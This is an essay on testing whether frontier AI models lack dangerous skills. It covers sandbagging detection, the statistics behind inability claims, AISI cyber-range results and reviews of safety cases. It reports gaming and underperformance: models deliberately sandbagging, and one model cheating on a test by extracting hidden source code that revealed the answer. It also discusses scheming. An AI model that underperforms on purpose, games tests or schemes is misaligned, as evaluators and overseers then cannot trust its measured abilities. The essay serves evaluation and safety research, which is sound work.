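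If training a model on one task improves its score on a different one, that does not settle whether the model had been underperforming. Training Cedar on the solution to a chemistry question raised its score on the hacking tasks by 17 points, although the solution teaches very little about hacking. But the honest comparison model also improved by ten points on reasoning puzzles after a lesson in programming. The test can also miss underperformance, since Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task, improved there only when the lesson was about that task.

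A cleaner test is to take something away from the model instead of teaching it something. Niyigaba and colleagues told four open models to answer questions wrongly and switched off a small share of their attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens). This recovered some of the lost accuracy. Switching off heads can't teach a model facts, so the models must already have had the knowledge. When the models were answering honestly, the same intervention lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 points. But the researchers chose which heads to switch off by comparing the model's activity when it was trying with its activity when it was not, and a tester can't make that comparison if a model never tries.

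The market children, by contrast, did not improve after brief hints. But training a model is much more than a hint because it changes the weights, so a fair comparison for the children would be a course of lessons. If a child could suddenly do every kind of long division after seeing one worked example, a teacher would reasonably suspect that the child already knew how, whereas if it took a term, the teacher would say the child had learned it.

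Testers can apply the same reasoning with a few controls:

- Train a weaker, trusted model on the same example. If it improves as much, the lesson probably teaches something that any model could pick up.
- Train the suspect on an example with the same layout but different content. If that works just as well, the layout was the obstacle.
- Test on problems that the example gives no help with.

The post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* explains why the last of these forces a tester to choose between two risks. Training on tasks very similar to the test may teach the model the skill, but training on less similar tasks may leave the sandbagging in place, as it did with Oak.

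Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it on an example, and the resulting skill is just as useful whether the training revealed it or taught it. The difference matters much more for a model that people can reach only through a chat window. They can't change its weights, but they might stumble on a prompt that brings out an ability it already has.

### No proof of a maximum

Even a tester who follows every step can't prove that the final score is the highest the model could reach. According to the post on capability elicitation, the case for training depends on the assumptions that a model underperforming on the test also underperforms on some of the training tasks, that training penalises it for this, and that the penalty is enough to change its behaviour.

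Any of these can fail, even if the model isn't hiding anything. Suppose a tester splits ten tasks at random, five for training and five for the test. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task ends up in the test, the training never addresses the problem. Human examples can also hold a model back. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to work like the experts might give up a method that suits it better. The tester can instead let the model try its own approaches and reward the ones that succeed, but this only works if the model sometimes succeeds.

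METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This wording makes clear that the claim is about what the testers know. METR also suggests having another team try to beat the result. If the first team reached 40% and the second reaches 55% on the same tasks, the elicitation gap in the first result was at least 15 points. If the second team also gets 40%, the gap may be zero, or both teams may have read the same papers and missed the same technique.

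Testers don't always need to find the most a model can do. If they are worried about lone attackers, it may be enough to try harder than any lone attacker could. The post gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably have more skill and time than a lone attacker. If the contractors keep testing as methods improve, the comparison holds up fairly well, because they can read the same new research as the attackers. It fails once anyone can download the model, because no team of contractors can stand in for everyone who might work on it.

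## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill

No tester can prove that a score is the highest a model could reach, but developers still have to decide whether to release the model. Many have relied on an inability claim, which is a claim that a model cannot do something, used to justify treating it as safe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers largely depended on such claims, whether or not they set out the argument behind them. The argument goes like this:

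1. A model with the dangerous skill would succeed at the test tasks if someone drew out its ability.
2. The testers drew out at least as much ability as a misuser could.
3. The model failed the test tasks.
4. Therefore, no misuser can get the dangerous skill out of the model.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth follows. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on safeguards. Even if users get past a filter on the model's output, they can't extract knowledge the model lacks. However, any of the three premises can be false without the test score showing it.

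### Tests easier and harder than the danger

Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use safer tasks that stand in for the attack. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, a developer first describes who might attack, what they might target and how. For example, a person without technical training might use a model to match a junior security specialist's ability to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks, such as hacking exercises, and uses evidence from experts or trials with people to show that those tasks are a good guide to the real skill.

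The template starts with the simplest attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. By the same reasoning, a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the test is no harder than the dangerous act. Failing to swim the English Channel, for example, doesn't show that someone can't swim one length of a pool.

Success on an easy test proves less. In the biology trials, models that answered written questions well gave novices little or no visible help in finishing laboratory work. Epoch AI reports a similar argument from people who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of its Claude Mythos models. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The lack of disasters so far is some evidence against the most alarming predictions,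 but it can also mean that few capable attackers have tried.

### What a misuser could get out of the model

Testers have some advantages over a misuser. They can often switch off the safeguards, and they know what a correct answer looks like. But they may have only a few weeks, while a misuser can keep trying for as long as the model is available and can use software that didn't exist when the testers finished.

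The software around a model, called its scaffold, can affect test results more than upgrading to a newer model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models in a basic scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built for a software-repair benchmark. Historically, even the newest model in the basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models. The gap was shrinking by 2025, but a tester who used only a basic scaffold could have reported less ability than outsiders were already getting from an older model. AISI acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate the most that models can do. A small token budget also lowers measured ability, as would sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

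Even the third premise, that the model failed, can be hard to establish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected attempts to cheat more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, so it is unclear whether Sol could have solved the task without cheating.

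### How much one failure should change our minds

Suppose that before a test, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. If the model has the skill, the test misses it 40% of the time, for example because of a poor prompt. A model without the skill always fails the test.

As with the mammogram problem, this is easier with counts. Imagine 200 such models, of which 100 have the skill. The test misses 40 of those, and the 100 models without the skill fail too. That makes 140 failures, and the chance that a model has the skill despite failing is

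40 / (40 + 100) = 29%.

If the test misses only 5% of the models with the skill, the figure falls to

5 / (5 + 100) = 5%.

In general, if p is the probability before the test and m is the miss rate, the probability after a failure is

P(skill | failure) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

The result depends on the starting belief as well as the test:

| Probability before the test | After failing a test that misses 40% | After failing a test that misses 5% |
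|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% |
| 80% | 62% | 17% |

The last row applies when a model's predecessor almost had the skill, or when a rival model of similar strength already has it. The developer then needs a much better test to reach the same confidence.

A second test helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two tests each miss 40% of capable models for unrelated reasons, 16 of the 100 capable models fail both, and the probability that a failing model has the skill falls from 29% after one test to 14% after both. If both tests miss the same models because they use the same poor scaffold, the probability stays at 29%.

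Nobody knows how often most real tests miss an ability that a model has. Testers could estimate this rate by deliberately locking abilities in some models, as in the research on sandbagging, and counting how often their usual procedure fails to recover them. Developers could also record how many of their past inability findings a later test overturned. Both methods could underestimate the rate, because locked abilities may be easier to recover than abilities that other models fail to show, and some findings may stand only because nobody has rechecked them.

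### No successes in 20 runs

Testers usually run a model several times on each task, and it may fail every time. If it succeeds with probability r on each independent run, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − r)²⁰. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 14%.

Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 20 runs 36% of the time. But if a misuser made 50 attempts with the same model, the chance of at least one success would be

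1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

Testers need 59 runs without a success to get the upper bound down to 5%, and 299 to get it down to 1%. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so 299 runs would cost about $3,000 for a single task. Testers can afford that for a few important tasks, but perhaps not for hundreds.

More runs can't fix a poor configuration. The 14% bound applies only to the prompt, tools, scaffold and budget that the testers used, and the model may succeed most of the time with better ones. If the token limit is too low, even twenty thousand runs would only give a very precise estimate of the success rate at that limit.

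### Stuck on the office computers

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, called "The Last Ones", simulates the 20-hour attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The other range, "Cooling Tower", focused on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places like factories and power plants. Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. The failure therefore did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

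Let q be the chance that the model gets through the IT sections, and r the chance that it then succeeds on the industrial ones. The chance of completing the range is q × r. If the model never gets through the IT sections, the test provides no information about r, and the model could still be excellent at industrial systems.

Testers could measure r by starting some runs beyond the IT sections. This measurement would matter most for an attacker who is good at breaking into office networks and needs help only with the machinery. For a model working alone from the office network, the failure on the whole range is more relevant, because the model would also have to get past the ordinary computers. That finding, however, applied only to AISI's configuration. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

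About a month later, in May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. It therefore succeeded in at least 30% of the Cooling Tower attempts that reached the industrial sections. We can't infer that the earlier checkpoint would have done the same, but both had the same name, so a reader who remembered only that "Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower" would have been out of date even though no new product had launched.

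### A network built to be hard

The April tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI did not deliberately plant a way in, as it had on the earlier ranges.

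AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards off, both OpenAI models took control of the target in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

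| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A mistake in the set-up made the range easier than AISI intended. According to the technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a misconfigured router let the model make its connections look as if they came from inside the network. It could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The Astra results don't show how the models would have done from the starting position AISI had planned. If Sol had the same unintended help, its failures are slightly stronger evidence that it couldn't do the task as AISI planned it.

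The simulated network also differed from a real company's in other ways. It had automatic protection but no security team watching it or responding to incidents, and AISI had switched off one of the protections in Windows because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations rely on. But AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. These caveats limit what the successes show about real networks, but they do little to support a claim that the models lack advanced hacking skills. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

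In September, the security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra, with more reassuring results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations tested different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But the September finding didn't rule out that Astra could break into some hardened networks.

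Irregular's results also suggest why an inability can disappear so suddenly. On its short network attack exercises, Sol averaged 94% and Astra 100%. On its exercises in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, Sol averaged 85% and Astra again 100%. These look like modest improvements, but small gains add up over a long task, as with Epoch AI's checklists for office work. Suppose that an attack needs 30 steps in a row and that a model has the same chance of succeeding at each:

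- at 85% per step, it completes the attack 0.85³⁰ = 0.8% of the time
- at 94% per step, 0.94³⁰ = 16%
- at 100% per step, every time

Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Testers should still report whether the model finished, how far it got, and how well it did on each separate step.

### From one model to "AI"

Research papers often generalize from one model's failure to all models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested.

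Many of those models were well behind the best available. Among the 12,668 papers with a calculable gap, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers they could examine in full reported when the researchers ran their tests. In the 746 papers with both a stated date and a score for the model, the median gap was just 3.52 points. Perhaps researchers who report dates also choose better models, or perhaps the estimated dates make the gap look too large. The median model was behind the best one in both cases.

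The papers' findings are even harder to interpret when settings are missing. Of the full papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary medical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning or web search. The abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a government report cites it. The finding may be accurate for the model and settings tested.

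*Frontier Lag* does not show that the best models would have succeeded where the weaker ones failed, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments. They write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Most of the papers also were not about dangerous skills. But a claim that AI can't help build a weapon can be repeated without its qualifications in the same way, and the consequences are worse if it is wrong.

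### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aerospace and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on inability, which lists dangerous abilities as red lines and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. The paper offers this sketch as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound.

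The format includes defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might fail even though the evidence for it is correct. "The hacking exercises are too unlike real attacks" is a defeater for the first premise of the inability argument. Once it is written into the case, the developer has to answer it or accept that the doubt remains.

Google DeepMind published a real example in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument had two parts:

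- To cause severe harm this way, a model would need to be as good as the best people at acting unnoticed, and also to understand its own situation well enough.
- In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise DeepMind for setting out its argument and releasing its tests, but challenge the first part of the argument. They give examples of severe damage that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million within 45 minutes.

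The second example falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses, but the first probably meets it. DeepMind could reply that a model with a secret goal usually has to avoid notice for longer than one bad update takes. That may be true, but then its claim should cover only harm of that kind. If a model can do severe harm without the skill the test measures, even a perfect test of that skill doesn't show the model is safe.

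The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the claim covered Gemini alone or Gemini with scaffolds, memory and tools. DeepMind didn't specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would have access, or how long the case would remain valid. The last omission matters because models are more useful when they understand their situation better, so developers want to improve that understanding. DeepMind was therefore working to give future models some of the abilities whose absence made this one safe. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid.

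### What developers and the EU ask for

Companies recognise the problem of weak elicitation in their safety frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, using the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in mid-2025, likewise called for testing models without safety training that could hide an ability, and for considering what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolds, expert prompts and further training.

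The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a similar standard. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose the most serious risks, signatories commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk of underestimating the model or missing sandbagging. They must elicit capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, with tools and scaffolds at least equal to those people are expected to use with the model. They must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test.

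These requirements are sensible, but phrases such as "state of the art" and "realistic attacker" leave a lot to the developer's judgment. Outsiders need detailed information about the tests to check that judgment, and they may not be free to publish everything. For example, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

A developer can also stop relying on the claim that its model lacks a dangerous skill before anyone proves that the model has it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was capable enough to require these safeguards under its policy, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. Anthropic added filters to block dangerous answers and stronger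 protection against theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI took a similar position on hacking in August 2026, saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. By December, AISI's results supported a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Waiting for a test like Zero Energy before taking the possibility seriously would have delayed OpenAI by about three months.

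### How much doubt is reasonable

One could object that testing can never rule out a dangerous skill in any model, because an untried prompt might still elicit it. If that possibility were enough to reject a claim that a model lacks the skill, developers would have no reason to run tests. They would have to restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones, which would hinder people who use models for medical research or to defend computer networks.

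When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them, and that Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter level. Tests can therefore distinguish between models even if they never remove all doubt about whether a model has a dangerous skill.

The calculation with the 200 models shows why. GPT-2, a model from 2019, struggled to write a coherent page. Suppose the chance it could plan a serious cyberattack was one in 10,000 before testing. Failing even a poor test that misses 40% of capable models would lower that chance to about one in 25,000. A new model whose predecessor almost passed starts from a much higher probability, so the same failure leaves much more doubt.

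The acceptable amount of doubt also depends on the stakes. Suppose safeguards would cost $1 million in lost uses and would prevent $10 million of expected harm if the model has the skill. They are worth adding if the chance that it has the skill is above 10%, so a 29% chance would justify them but a 5% chance would not. If they would instead prevent $1 billion of harm, they are worth adding at any probability above 0.1%, and neither of the two tests would justify leaving them out. These sums are crude because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a pandemic, but they show why developers can reasonably accept a weak test for plagiarism and reject it for biological weapons.

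A doubt should also be specific enough to investigate. If the doubt is that the model got stuck on the IT sections, testers can remove that obstacle. A general worry that there may be some prompt nobody has thought of is better dealt with by leaving a margin for error.

### Margins, configurations and expiry dates

A safety margin means acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, and Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to do this. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind sets each threshold low enough that if a model stays below it, models developed before the next regular round of tests should also stay below the dangerous level.

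A margin has to cover both progress between tests and whatever the current test failed to draw out. Imagine a developer that considers a model dangerous once it can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and that tests every six months. If the length of such tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows by a factor of

2^(6/4.7) = 2.4

between tests. In AISI's July study, a larger token budget also raised the estimate for the leading models about sevenfold. A developer that tests with the smaller budget should therefore set the alert threshold at about

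40 / (2.4 × 7) = 2.4 hours.

The developer could shrink this very large margin by testing with the larger budget, so it has a reason to improve its elicitation. The margin might still be too small, because both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the February trend.

An inability claim should also state the test configuration. "The model can't carry out cyberattacks" is too broad for any test to support. A better claim is "In November, this checkpoint completed none of 20 runs on this range, with safeguards off, a basic scaffold and 100 million tokens per run." This is less convenient to quote, but another team can repeat the test or try to beat the result. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and tying each result to an exact model version. They also cite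 a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in training and elicitation methods, or sooner if a model became much more capable. Six months would have been too long for the Cooling Tower result, which a new checkpoint overturned within weeks. A claim should also expire when the developer updates the model, gives it new tools or raises its budget, or when someone else publishes a much better scaffold.

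An expiry date is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight. The developer has to consider the scaffolds and budgets that attackers may have years later, so the safety case needs a wider margin at release.
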